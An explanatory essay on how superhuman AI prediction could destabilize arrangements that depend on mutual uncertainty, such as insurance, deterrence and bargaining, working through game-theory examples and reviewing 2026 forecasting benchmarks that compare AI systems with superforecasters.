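# Can superhuman prediction destabilize equilibria that depend on mutual uncertainty?

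## What does it mean for a stable arrangement to depend on ignorance?

Mutual uncertainty means that each party to an arrangement lacks some fact, about the future or about the other party, that would change what it does. Many stable arrangements depend on it, at least in part. Insurance works because neither the company nor its customers know who will fall ill. Nuclear deterrence works partly because neither side can find all of the other's weapons. Buyers and sellers haggle without knowing each other's limits, and contractors submit sealed bids without knowing their rivals' bids. If AI systems learn to predict or infer these facts far better than people can, somebody will have the missing fact, and the arrangement might collapse, continue with different winners, or hardly change.

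To start describing a stable arrangement that depends on ignorance, we need only four terms from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

### Equilibrium, mixed strategy, private information, common knowledge

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each party, in which no party can gain by changing only its own strategy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a couple who lose each other in a department store with four floors. If both go to the second floor, they meet, and neither has a reason to go elsewhere as long as the other goes there. The same is true of each of the other floors, so there are at least four equilibria. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, and the definition doesn't determine which one people will end up in.

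A mixed strategy is a random choice among actions, with set probabilities. The standard example is matching pennies, in which two players show heads or tails at the same moment, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A player whose choice the opponent can foresee will lose, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose at random, with equal chances of heads and tails. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), theorists disagree about what a mixed strategy is. Some think the player literally leaves the decision to a coin or a die, while others think the probabilities describe the opponents' uncertainty about what the player will do. On the second reading, the equilibrium consists of that uncertainty rather than merely depending on it.

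Private information is a fact that one party knows and the other does not, such as the lowest price a house seller would accept. It differs from shared ignorance, where nobody in the arrangement knows the fact.

A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose every student in a class has heard that the instructor will be late, but each thinks nobody else has. They all know it, but it isn't common knowledge until one of them says it aloud to the class. The distinction matters for prediction because people react to what they believe others know as well as to the facts.

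An equilibrium depends on ignorance if giving one party the missing fact would make anyone want to act differently. The equilibrium in matching pennies does, because a player who learns what the other coin will show can do better by choosing a side than by tossing his own coin. The equilibrium for the couple in the department store doesn't depend on ignorance. If the husband could predict with certainty that his wife will go to the second floor, he would go there too, since he already wants to go wherever she goes, so better prediction makes that equilibrium easier to reach.

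### Ignorance about nature, about traits and about choices

People can be ignorant of different kinds of facts, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* shows. A traveller wants to cross a river that has three bridges. The first is safe, rocks sometimes fall on the second, and cobras live on the third. By watching for a while, he might work out that the rocks would kill him 10% of the time and the cobras 20%. He can reduce this ignorance about nature simply by studying the bridges, because neither the rocks nor the cobras respond to his plans.

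Suppose an armed pursuer is now on the far bank and will catch the traveller only if she waits at the bridge he picks. The safe bridge is the obvious choice, so she will expect it, and perhaps he should risk the rocks. But she can follow that reasoning too, and the same problem arises if he turns to the bridge with the cobras or back to the safe one. Neither knows which bridge the other will choose. A forecast of her choice differs from a forecast of rockfalls because she can move to another bridge if she learns that he has it.

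The traveller may also not know whether the pursuer is willing to shoot. Her willingness is a trait she can hide or fake but can't change that afternoon. Costs, resolve and reservation prices (the highest price a buyer would pay, or the lowest a seller would accept) are traits in this sense. Game theorists usually treat uncertainty about such traits as uncertainty about payoffs, meaning what each outcome is worth to each player. The economist John Harsanyi argued in the late 1960s that all uncertainty about how a game is set up can be reduced to uncertainty about payoffs.

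The boundaries aren't exact. An enemy hunting a submarine that sailed last week is looking for the result of a choice the captain has already made, rather than predicting a future one. The submarine's location still belongs with choices, since the captain could have gone elsewhere and can move again.

Sorted this way, the arrangements look roughly as follows.

| Arrangement | Ignorance about nature | Ignorance about another's traits | Ignorance about another's choice |
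| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insurance | Who will fall ill or have an accident | Sometimes, what customers know about their own health | |
| Nuclear deterrence | | Whether the other side would really retaliate | Where the other side has put its weapons |
| Bargaining, over prices or in a crisis | | Costs, resolve, reservation prices | |
| Sealed-bid auction | Sometimes, what the object will turn out to be worth | What the object is worth to rivals | What rivals bid |
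| Long-run cooperation | When outside events will end the relationship | | When the partner means to quit |

Insurance depends mostly on ignorance about nature, and bargaining mostly on ignorance about traits. Deterrence and sealed bidding each depend on at least two kinds of ignorance, so a predictor might remove one and leave the other. A state that could track every enemy submarine would still not know whether the enemy's leaders would launch missiles from any that survived an attack. A bidder who knew what a painting was worth to a rival would still have to guess how far below that value the rival would bid.

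### What "destabilize" can mean

In the most literal sense, a stable arrangement depends on ignorance if its equilibrium stops existing once somebody has the missing information, because at least one party then does better by changing course. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2015) discusses a textbook case with two firms that make the same product. If both choose their output at the same time, they earn equal profits. If one firm moves first and the other sees its choice, the first firm produces more, and the second does best by cutting back.

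Suppose the price is 12 minus total output and production costs nothing. If the firms choose at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16, at a price of 4. If the second firm can see the first firm's choice, producing 4 each is no longer an equilibrium, because the first firm gains by raising its output. It makes 6 units, and the second firm's best reply is 3. The price falls to 3, and the firms earn 18 and 9. The second firm is therefore worse off for having the extra information. It would like to promise to ignore what it sees and make 4 units, but the promise isn't believable, because once the first firm has made 6, the second earns more by making 3.

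An arrangement can also stay in place but leave people worse off. If insurers match each premium closely to that person's foreseeable illnesses, policies protect against much less than they used to. Insurers might still sell them and customers might still buy them, with nobody having a reason to stop, so someone looking only for a market collapse would miss the harm.

Finally, an arrangement can survive with the same total gains divided differently. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) describes such a game. A treasure worth 1 lies in one of two places with equal probability, and two players each search one place. If they pick different places, the player who picks the right one gets the whole treasure. If they pick the same place, they split it, even when that place is wrong. With no information, each expects 1/2. If an AI adviser tells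 only one of them where the treasure is, that player always goes to the right place and shares the treasure half the time, so she expects 3/4 and her rival 1/4, and the total is still 1.

More than one of these meanings can apply to the same event. In the example of the two firms, the old equilibrium disappeared, one firm gained, the other lost, their joint profit fell from 32 to 27, and customers paid less. Whether the change was harmful depends on whose interests are considered. Bertschinger and colleagues also point out that many games have several equilibria and that a change in information can alter how many there are, so it may be unclear which old outcome to compare with which new one. People who claim that prediction "would lead to" some result often assume a particular comparison without saying so.

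### What counts as superhuman prediction

A predictor, here, is any person, model or service that forecasts events or infers hidden facts or choices better than the other parties can. It is superhuman if it does this far better than any person could. A superhuman predictor can still make mistakes, and it may be superhuman at predicting one thing and useless at predicting another. Its effect on an arrangement depends on what it predicts, who has the prediction, and whether the others know that somebody has it.

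In the treasure game, the value of the adviser's help depends on who has it. When only one player had it, it was worth a quarter of the treasure to that player. If the adviser tells both players where the treasure is, both go there and split it, so each is back to 1/2. So an AI service that anyone can buy may have quite different effects from an equally good one that a single firm or government keeps to itself.

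Whether the others know is easier to overlook. Teneketzis and Castanon (1987), in *Informational Aspects of a Class of Subjective Games of Incomplete Information*, studied two-player games in which chance picks one of two sets of payoffs, and they sorted the cases by who learns the result. Under public information both players learn it. Under what they call private information one player learns it, and it is common knowledge which one. Under secret information one player learns it and the other has no idea that this has happened. (Economists mostly use "private information" more loosely, for the secret case as well.)

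In one game, where the players start with different views of the odds, whether a player benefits from being informed depends on whether his opponent knows about it. If the second player learns the result in secret, the first player plays as before and the second gains. If the first player knows that the second is informed, he may switch to a safer move. For some payoffs, the informed player then does worse than if neither player had learned anything.

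Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, argued that examples like this one don't show that information itself hurts, because they compare two different games. When both situations are part of one larger game, and one player's information improves while everyone else's stays the same, that player cannot end up worse off at equilibrium. If Neyman is right, the harm to an informed party comes from how others react to its being informed. The value of a prediction therefore depends partly on secrecy, and a rival's belief in a predictor could change the rival's behaviour even if the predictor were not very good.

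### A game with three cards

Kuhn poker, named after the mathematician Harold Kuhn, illustrates all of this at once. It is the smallest version of poker that still involves bluffing. The deck is a king, a queen and a jack. Ann and Bob each put in a dollar and take one card, and the remaining card stays face down. Ann acts first and can bet one more dollar or check (pass). If one of them bets, the other must either call by matching the dollar or fold and lose the pot. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

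Neither player can do well by being predictable. If Bob holds the queen and Ann bets, he can't tell whether she has the king or is bluffing with the jack, and in equilibrium he calls one time in three. When he holds the jack and Ann checks, he bluffs one time in three. With best play on both sides, Ann loses 1/18 of a dollar per hand on average because she has to act first.

*Kuhn Poker with Cheating and Its Detection* (Metzner and Zwillinger, 2020) analyzes the game when a player peeks at the face-down card. Because the deck has only three cards, peeking reveals the opponent's hand.

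| Who can see both hands | Ann's average result per hand, in dollars |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody | −1/18 |
| Ann, and Bob knows it | +2/18 |
| Ann, and Bob has no idea | +6/18 |
| Bob, and Ann knows it | −2/18 |
| Bob, and Ann has no idea | −4/18 |
| Both, and both know it | 0 |

The rows where the victim has no idea correct two mistakes in the original, which has 7/18 and −12/18. Metzner and Zwillinger counted a called bluff as a loss of one dollar instead of two in one case and left out Ann's winnings in the other.

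Peeking improves Ann's result by 3/18 if Bob knows about it and by 7/18 if he doesn't, because he can adapt only if he knows. Ann never bluffs when she sees that he holds the king, but she still has reason to bluff when he holds the queen, so he does best to call her bets with the queen two times in three instead of one in three. His old strategy is no longer part of any equilibrium, and the new one limits his losses. If he doesn't know she peeks, he keeps calling one time in three, which Ann exploits.

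When both players can see both hands, neither can bluff. The player with the lower card folds to any bet, the player with the higher card wins the other's first dollar, and average winnings are zero. Ann does slightly better than in the honest game because acting first no longer costs her anything. Metzner and Zwillinger found that the average is already zero when each player peeks 90% of the time, and that small changes in how often either one peeks make no difference.

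Ann's advantage also depends on what she can see, and foreseeing Bob's choice can be worth more than knowing his card. Suppose she has the jack and an unsuspecting Bob has the queen. If she knows his card, her best move is to bluff. He folds two times in three, which wins her a dollar, and calls one time in three, which costs her two, so on average she breaks even. Now suppose she can't see his card but can read from his face whether he would call a bet. She bets only when he would fold and checks when he would call, which loses her one dollar instead of two, so on average she earns a third of a dollar.

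Every dollar Ann wins in this game comes from Bob, so peeking can't leave them both poorer. Insurance, deterrence and trade are different because all the parties can lose at once.

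## How can more information leave everyone worse off?

Free information can't lower the expected payoff of someone whose outcome depends only on his own choices and on nature. The statistician David Blackwell proved a general version of this in the early 1950s. As Bertschinger and colleagues explain it, adding noise to a signal can never raise such a person's expected payoff. Blackwell also proved that any other change to the signal would help with at least one decision. Noise can't help because someone with the clear signal could add the noise himself, by rolling dice, and then act as he would have acted on the noisy signal. The clear signal therefore leaves him every plan he had with the noisy one, and may allow better ones.

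Suppose the traveller at the river finds the safe bridge closed, and nobody is chasing him. He takes the bridge with the rocks and survives 90% of the time. If someone tells him each day whether rocks will fall, he can take the bridge with the cobras only on days when they will, and his chance of survival rises to 98%. If he ignores the forecasts, it stays at 90%.

This assumes that rocks fall equally often whether or not he gets forecasts, whereas a pursuer may react to them. Ponssard (1976), in *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations*, identified this as one of the main differences between competitive and other decisions: competitors are part of a player's environment, and they may change when he investigates the rest of it. The traveller can still ignore the forecasts, but that won't bring back the pursuer's old behaviour unless she believes that he will ignore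 them. (Information can also do harm by arriving before people have insured against it, as the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971.)

### A true answer that lowers the payoff

Mattsson and colleagues constructed a game in which a defender ends up worse off when an AI privately tells her the truth. The truth is A or B with equal probability. The defender can guess which it is or decline to guess. At the same time, an attacker chooses L or R. The defender's payoff comes first in each cell below.

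| | Attacker chooses L | Attacker chooses R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defender guesses correctly | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Defender declines to guess | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Defender guesses wrongly | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

Without the AI, a guess is wrong half the time, so guessing gives the defender an average of −4 against L and −3 against R. Declining gives her 1 against L and 3 against R, so she declines. The attacker expects this and chooses R, so she gets 3.

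With the AI, she can always guess correctly, which gives her more than declining would, whichever move the attacker makes (2 instead of 1, or 4 instead of 3). But the attacker knows about the AI, so he expects a correct guess and switches to L, which leaves her with 2.

The AI makes no mistakes here and has the same goal as the defender. Once the attacker has switched to L, silence from the AI wouldn't help her, since she would then get only 1. The loss comes entirely from the attacker's reaction to the AI. If he hadn't known about it, he would have stayed with R and she would have earned 4.

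### How silence comes to mean weakness

In another of their games, the AI can speak only in public, but it can prove what it says. The defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. The attacker doesn't know which, and chooses between a major attack, a minor attack and no attack.

| Attacker's choice | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Major attack | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |
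| Minor attack | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| No attack | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

Without AI, the attacker expects 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from staying away. So he launches a minor attack, and the defender gets 2 whether she is strong or weak.

Once the AI is added, a strong defender gets 3, because the AI proves her strength to the attacker and he stays away. If she is weak, the AI discloses nothing, because proof of weakness would invite a major attack. But the attacker knows that the AI would have proved her strength if it could, so he infers from the lack of proof that she is weak. He launches a major attack, and she gets −10. Her average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5, while the attacker's rises from 1.5 to 2.5, a gain much smaller than her loss.

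Economists call this kind of chain reaction unravelling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published the classic analyses in separate papers in 1981. It is easier to see with more than two types. Suppose ten used cars are worth $1,000, $2,000 and so on up to $10,000. Each owner knows what her car is worth, but buyers don't, and a free inspection would certify its value. If nobody shows a certificate, buyers pay the average, $5,500, so the owners of the five best cars can get more by showing theirs. The remaining cars are worth $3,000 on average, so the owners of the $4,000 and $5,000 cars show theirs too, and so on until only the worst car is left. Unravelling requires that proof be free and hard to fake, and that buyers know every owner could get it.

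Unravelling leaves the average car price at $5,500, so the owners of good cars gain what the owners of bad ones lose. The defender loses on average because proving she is strong raises her payoff by only 1, while being exposed as weak lowers it by 12. So whether unravelling is a transfer or an overall loss depends on how others treat those it exposes.

The outcome also depends on how often the AI can prove a strong defender's strength. If it can do so only some of the time, and the attacker knows how often, then with these payoffs he launches a major attack on a defender who shows no proof only if he is more than 75% sure that she is weak. He reaches that level of confidence once the AI can prove the strength of more than two thirds of strong defenders. Just below that threshold, the defender's average payoff is about 2.3, which is better than with no AI, because some strong defenders escape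 attack and all other defenders still face only a minor one. Just above it, her average payoff is about −4. In a game like this, a steadily improving AI would help the defender at first, then suddenly harm her greatly when it crossed the threshold.

People don't fully follow the logic in experiments. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a simple game in which a sender had private information and could choose whether to disclose it to a receiver. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, so senders could gain by withholding bad news.

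That kind of naivety would protect the weak defender. An attacker who inferred nothing from the defender's silence would stick to the minor attack, leaving her with a payoff of 2 if weak and 3 if strong. An AI advising the attacker could remove this protection just by explaining what silence implies, even if it had no information about her.

### When information can't hurt its owner

These losses couldn't occur in a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. At equilibrium in such a game, each player gets exactly the most she can guarantee herself whatever the other does. New information can't lower that guarantee, because all her old strategies are still available. In other games, people often earn more than they can guarantee, and they can lose the difference. In the guessing game, the defender could guarantee herself only 1 without the AI, but she earned 3.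 The AI raised her guarantee to 2, but her earnings fell to 2.

So peeking helps Ann in Kuhn poker even when Bob knows about it. This result assumes that both players agree on the odds and that only one of them gets the information. When an AI adviser can speak only in public, the effect depends on what it announces. Mattsson and colleagues describe a zero-sum game with four equally likely states. Only the defender's choice matters in two states, and only the attacker's matters in the other two. If the AI announces every state, each player wins half the time, the same as without the AI. If it announces only the two states in which the defender's choice matters, the defender wins three quarters of the time.

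Advice on how to play is harder to target at one player. Their main theorem concerns an AI that works out strategies for players who lack the computing power to do it themselves. In almost all two-player zero-sum games, anyone who knows the defender's best strategy can find the attacker's best strategy with comparatively little extra computation. So if the AI's public advice always lets the defender play optimally, it also lets an attacker with at least as much computing power play optimally.

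Bertschinger and colleagues proved that in almost every game, including zero-sum games, some small change would give a player more information and a lower payoff. This is compatible with the zero-sum result because they count information in bits, and a player can gain bits about something useless while losing bits about something important. For example, the traveller would be worse off if he gave up his rockfall forecasts for a detailed catalogue of the cobras' markings. Blackwell's theorem doesn't cover such swaps, because the new signal isn't a clearer version of the old one.

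Information also can't hurt when everyone wants the same outcome. *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) identified a class of games in which all players benefit from more information. Roughly, these are games with one outcome that is best for every player, like the couple trying to meet in the department store.

A player is also safe if nobody else knows that she has the information. The others then act as before, so Blackwell's reasoning applies to her as it does to someone facing nature. Secrecy needn't be complete, because Neyman's proof for the case where only one player's information improves also covers cases where the others know she might be informed.

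Neyman's result is consistent with everyone being worse off, as a larger version of the guessing game shows. Suppose there are many defenders, and attackers know what share of them have the AI but can't tell which ones. If fewer than half have it, attackers choose R, and defenders get 4 with the AI and 3 without it. If more than half have it, attackers choose L, and defenders get 2 with it and 1 without it. In both cases, having the AI makes a defender better off by exactly 1, as one would expect from his result, so all of them will buy it at any price below 1. Each then gets 2 minus the price, but would have had 3 if the AI didn't exist. A defender who refuses to buy does even worse and gets 1, because attackers assume that she has the AI and choose L.

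Whoever sells the AI benefits from this. Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990), in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, called such an outsider, who has information that matters to the players, a maven. They measured the maven's power by the set of outcomes it could make the game's only equilibrium by choosing what to tell the players.

### When cheaper information makes its buyer poorer

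A buyer of information can be worse off when its price falls. Young and Belmonte (2020), in *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information*, studied games in which one player can pay an "oracle" for a chance to learn the other's choice. The oracle either answers correctly or gives no answer, and a larger payment makes an answer more likely. An AI that could accurately simulate an opponent would be an oracle of this kind.

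One of their games amounts to hide-and-seek. Bob hides in one of two places and Ann searches one. If she finds him, she gets 4 and he loses 1. If she doesn't, she gets 0 and he gets 2. Bob can also refuse to play, in which case both get 0. Without an oracle, both choose a place at random, and on average Ann gets 2 and Bob gets 0.5. If Ann always knew where he was, Bob would lose 1 every time he played, so he would refuse, and both would get nothing.

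A little information does help Ann. Bob expects to gain from playing as long as the chance that the oracle gives him away is below one in three. Above that, he does better to stay out. The table applies Young and Belmonte's formulas to a case where doubling the chance of an answer costs four times as much.

| Price of a one-in-three chance of an answer | Chance Ann buys | How often Bob plays | Ann's average, after paying | Bob's average |
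| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No oracle | None | Always | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.67 | 1/6 | Always | 2.17 | 0.25 |
| 0.33 | 1/3 | Always | 2.33 | 0 |
| 0.11 | 1/3 | 1/3 of the time | 0.78 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 1/3 | 1/9 of the time | 0.26 | 0 |
| Free, and always answers | 1 | Never | 0 | 0 |

Ann does best when a one-in-three chance costs 0.33. At prices below about 0.29, she would be better off if the oracle didn't exist. If Bob always played, she would buy more than a one-in-three chance at these low prices, and he would lose on average. So he stays out often enough that extra information isn't worth its price to her, and she misses out on what she would have gained from the games he skips.

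Nearly free information can also leave both sides of a trade worse off than they could be if it were free. In *Learning Before Trading*, Ravid, Roesler and Szentes (2021) modelled a buyer who can pay to learn privately how much an object is worth to her before the seller names a price. When learning is free, there are several equilibria, and buyer and seller agree on which are better. As the cost of learning falls towards zero, the outcome approaches the equilibrium that is worst for both.

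These results depend on the payoffs the modellers chose, so they show that such losses are possible but not that they are common. If Bob lost nothing when Ann found him, for instance, he would have no reason to refuse to play.

### Promising not to know

Ann would gain if she could promise, without giving up answers entirely, to keep her chance of getting one just below one in three, and Bob believed her. He would then keep playing, and at a negligible price she would earn almost 2.67.

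The defender in Mattsson and colleagues' games would also do better if the AI could commit in advance to saying nothing useful. She would get 3 instead of 2 in the guessing game, and 2 instead of −3.5 on average in the game of strength. In the game of strength, the AI would have to keep quiet even when she was strong and proof of it would help her.

A player sometimes gains from having less information. *Forecasting and Manipulating the Forecasts of Others* (Babichenko, 2026) computes equilibria for two players who push a shared quantity in opposite directions and see it only through noise. One player's penalty for the same effort is four times the other's. If a planner divides a fixed amount of accuracy between them, their combined loss is lowest when all of it goes to the player with the smaller penalty. The badly informed player then pushes less, the other wastes less effort pushing back,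 and both have lower losses. But in a related version where both face the same penalty for effort, letting them share their signals also lowers both players' losses, so ignorance is not generally better in contests like this one.

A promise not to seek information is hard to keep because, once others believe it, the person who made it can gain by breaking it. If the attacker in the guessing game believes that the defender won't consult the AI, he chooses R, and she can then raise her payoff from 3 to 4 by consulting it. He can work this out, so her promise alone won't persuade him.

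Being trustworthy doesn't help if others can't see it. *Hidden Commitment Power Is Powerless* (Li 2026) studies people who offer contracts they may be tempted to back out of, when only they know how strong the temptation is. In equilibrium, under a standard restriction on what others infer from unexpected offers, they all behave and earn as if everyone knew they were the least reliable type. Li's model is about contracts, but if the same logic applies to promises not to look, a defender would gain nothing from having self-control unless the attacker could observe it.

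Limiting what one can see may work better than promising not to use what one sees. In Whitmeyer's *Bayesian Elicitation* (2019), one player sends a signal and the other chooses between two actions. The second player does just as well by limiting in advance how clearly she will see the signal as by committing to a particular response. *Ignorance Is Bliss* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about a firm that would like to commit to investing only when its manager is good enough. The firm gains less from acting on noisier information, which partly makes up for its inability to commit.

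That solution works only if the firm's information stays noisy. A firm that has chosen a crude test can't easily reverse its choice if a better test would take years to develop. But if the firm can privately buy an accurate prediction at any time, the crude test no longer limits what it knows, and outsiders have no reason to believe otherwise.

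## How well can AI predict now, and what limits will remain?

By late 2026, AI systems forecast public events about as accurately as the best human forecasters, and much faster and more cheaply. They aren't yet superhuman in accuracy. A typical AI forecaster is a language model inside a program that makes it search for evidence, split the question into parts and combine several estimates. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked one such system whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Its forecast took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and put the chance at 7%. A rival company's system gave 8.8%, and a human with a strong forecasting record gave 5–10%.

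### Tests against the best human forecasters

ForecastBench compares AI with superforecasters, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's term for forecasters with exceptional records. Half of its questions are about data series such as share prices, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters were still ahead of every model. In July 2026, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above superforecasters on the market questions, which no AI had done before.

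ForecastBench starts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. ForecastBench adjusts for the difficulty of the questions and converts the average to an index, 100 × (1 − √Brier), on which always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports scores of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best AI and 62.8 for ordinary people. A forecaster could score 68.9 by giving 68.9% to everything that happened and 31.1% to everything that didn't. The gap between the best AI and the superforecasters is trivial, and both are closer to guessing than to perfect foresight.

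*Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes that AI systems are level with superforecasters. It objects that the human scores come from a single round in July 2024, in which the superforecasters worked largely alone. The AI systems answered later questions, and the institute concedes that its statistical adjustment for this difference grows less reliable over time.

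Another doubt is about the market questions, because forecasters can see a recent market price when they answer. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared 527 entries with the prices they had to work from. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. ForecastBench's own simple models had a median score of 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while repeating the price unchanged would have earned about 70.9. No market publishes a price for a submarine's position or a buyer's limit, so skill that leans on market prices may not carry over to such facts. On the other side, a founder told Alexander that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months, which it couldn't have done by copying prices. (Founders whose systems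 lost money are less likely to mention it.)

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a more recent comparison called FutureEval. Ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. *FutureEval Spring Results* defines the score on a yes-or-no question as 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened. The last column below converts each average lead into the probability the professionals would have given to what happened if the bots had given it 50%.

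| Season | Professionals' lead, points per question | Professionals' probability if the bots gave 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 | 56.0% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 | 54.7% |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 | 59.7% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.03 | 61.1% |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | 50.6% |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | 50.1% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the latest gap. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large 93.5% of the time. This doesn't prove the teams are equal, because the same figures imply a margin of error of about six points either way. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

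Metaculus also runs the Metaculus Cup, which is open to the public. An AI system from the company Preseen came third in spring 2026. On 20 August, with the summer Cup still under way, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen, considers these closer to exhibition results than to strict head-to-head contests. The rankings call for caution partly because many people enter the Cup but answer few questions. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, one of Metaculus's own simple bots came 33rd of 1,130 in spring, but it was also 33rd of the 54 entrants who answered more than three quarters of the questions.

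### What the tests leave out

Typical forecasting questions are about how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, or whether a company will file for a stock-market listing by a certain date. But someone deciding whether to attack or make an offer needs a conditional forecast of what the other side will do if she acts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tried conditional questions about a year earlier and found that AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted in November 2026 thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

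A correct conditional forecast can still mislead people about causes. For example, a stock-market crash may be more likely if the opposition wins an election, but only because a bad economy causes both. The institute is using a computer strategy game to test whether AI can distinguish causation from correlation. Researchers can replay the game from the same point with one thing changed.

Errors in forecasting rare events barely affect accuracy scores. Suppose an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance and a forecaster says 1 in 100. The forecast is ten times too high, but it worsens his expected Brier score by less than 0.0001, and a season of 100 questions would probably not reveal the error. High average accuracy is therefore weak evidence that forecasts of nuclear war or once-a-century floods are accurate.

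Forecasters have also done badly on AI progress itself. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, that year. AI solved one within months. One surprise proves little, but *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that superforecasters underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress by more than AI experts did.

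Forecasting tests exclude hidden facts, because a test can score only questions whose answers become public. Some questions do concern government choices. According to Good Judgment, the Financial Times tested an AI system on the US central bank's interest-rate decisions and found that it did about as well as the market. But this shows little about predicting an opponent, because central banks generally try not to surprise people, while military planners often try to.

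### Predicting a particular person

Researchers test how well AI can predict individuals by giving a language model a person's earlier answers and asking it to answer new questions as that person would. They call the result a digital twin. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a set of 2,058 Americans who each answered 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and economic choices. The twins' accuracy was about 0.72. This was 88% of the accuracy people achieved when they answered the same questions again two weeks later, which implies that people matched their own earlier answers at a rate of about 0.82. A predictor that knew what had happened to someone in those two weeks might exceed that rate by foreseeing some of the changes in their answers.

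The twins' accuracy depends little on knowing the individual. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins with a person's full set of answers scored 0.748 on new studies, twins with only demographic facts, such as age and sex, scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629. So the models had learned what people of a certain kind tend to say, and the other personal data made no detectable difference. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly found that, in many set-ups, models predicting personality scores stayed close to population averages, so their low average error was not evidence that they had captured individual differences. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though only for some traits.

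GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may do better. Training models on people's choices, instead of giving them biographies, may also help. One model, Centaur, was trained on 10 million choices that more than 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments, and it predicted people outside its training data better than psychologists' models did. But nobody in these studies had a reason to be unpredictable, whereas a negotiator or a naval captain does, and might change plans after learning that a model had predicted them.

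### Limits that more intelligence does not remove

Some events have no cause that a predictor could discover. On the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics, nothing determines when a radioactive atom will decay. If a player in matching pennies uses a quantum random-number generator to choose heads or tails, and nobody can see the result early, even a predictor who knows the player's character perfectly will guess right only half the time.

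Other systems follow fixed laws but magnify tiny differences. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. Measurements 1,000 times as accurate would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because an error grows about 1,000-fold in ten doublings. In the real atmosphere, the smallest disturbances grow fastest, so the gain would be even smaller. A smarter forecaster can make better use of the measurements but can't recover details that no instrument recorded.

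Missing data limits prediction even where nothing is random or chaotic. Suppose 100 people have identical medical records and 30 of them will fall ill. The best forecast from those records is 30% for each person, which gives an average Brier score of 0.21, and more thought about the same records can't improve it. A more intelligent forecaster could help by inventing a new test that separates the 30 from the 70. Whether this limit lasts depends on what people can measure, and that differs greatly between a disease, the location of a submarine and the most a buyer will pay.

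### Forecasts that change what they forecast

People may react to a forecast in ways that change the outcome. A warning of a bank run can cause one, and a warning of a traffic jam can prevent one by sending drivers elsewhere. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon, in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* (1954), showed that a public forecast of human behaviour can in principle be reliable even if each correction to it provokes a new reaction.

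Suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but some voters favour the underdog, so she loses half a point for each point by which the published forecast exceeds 50%. If the forecaster publishes 60%, she gets 55%. If he corrects the forecast to 55%, she gets 57.5%. But if he publishes about 56.7%, she gets the share he forecast.

Such a forecast exists under general conditions. Let p be the published vote share and f(p) the actual share once voters have reacted to it. Both lie between 0 and 1, so f(p) is at least p when p is 0 and at most p when p is 1. If f is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump, then f(p) must equal p for at least one p from 0 to 1. A forecast of that value, called a fixed point, comes true.

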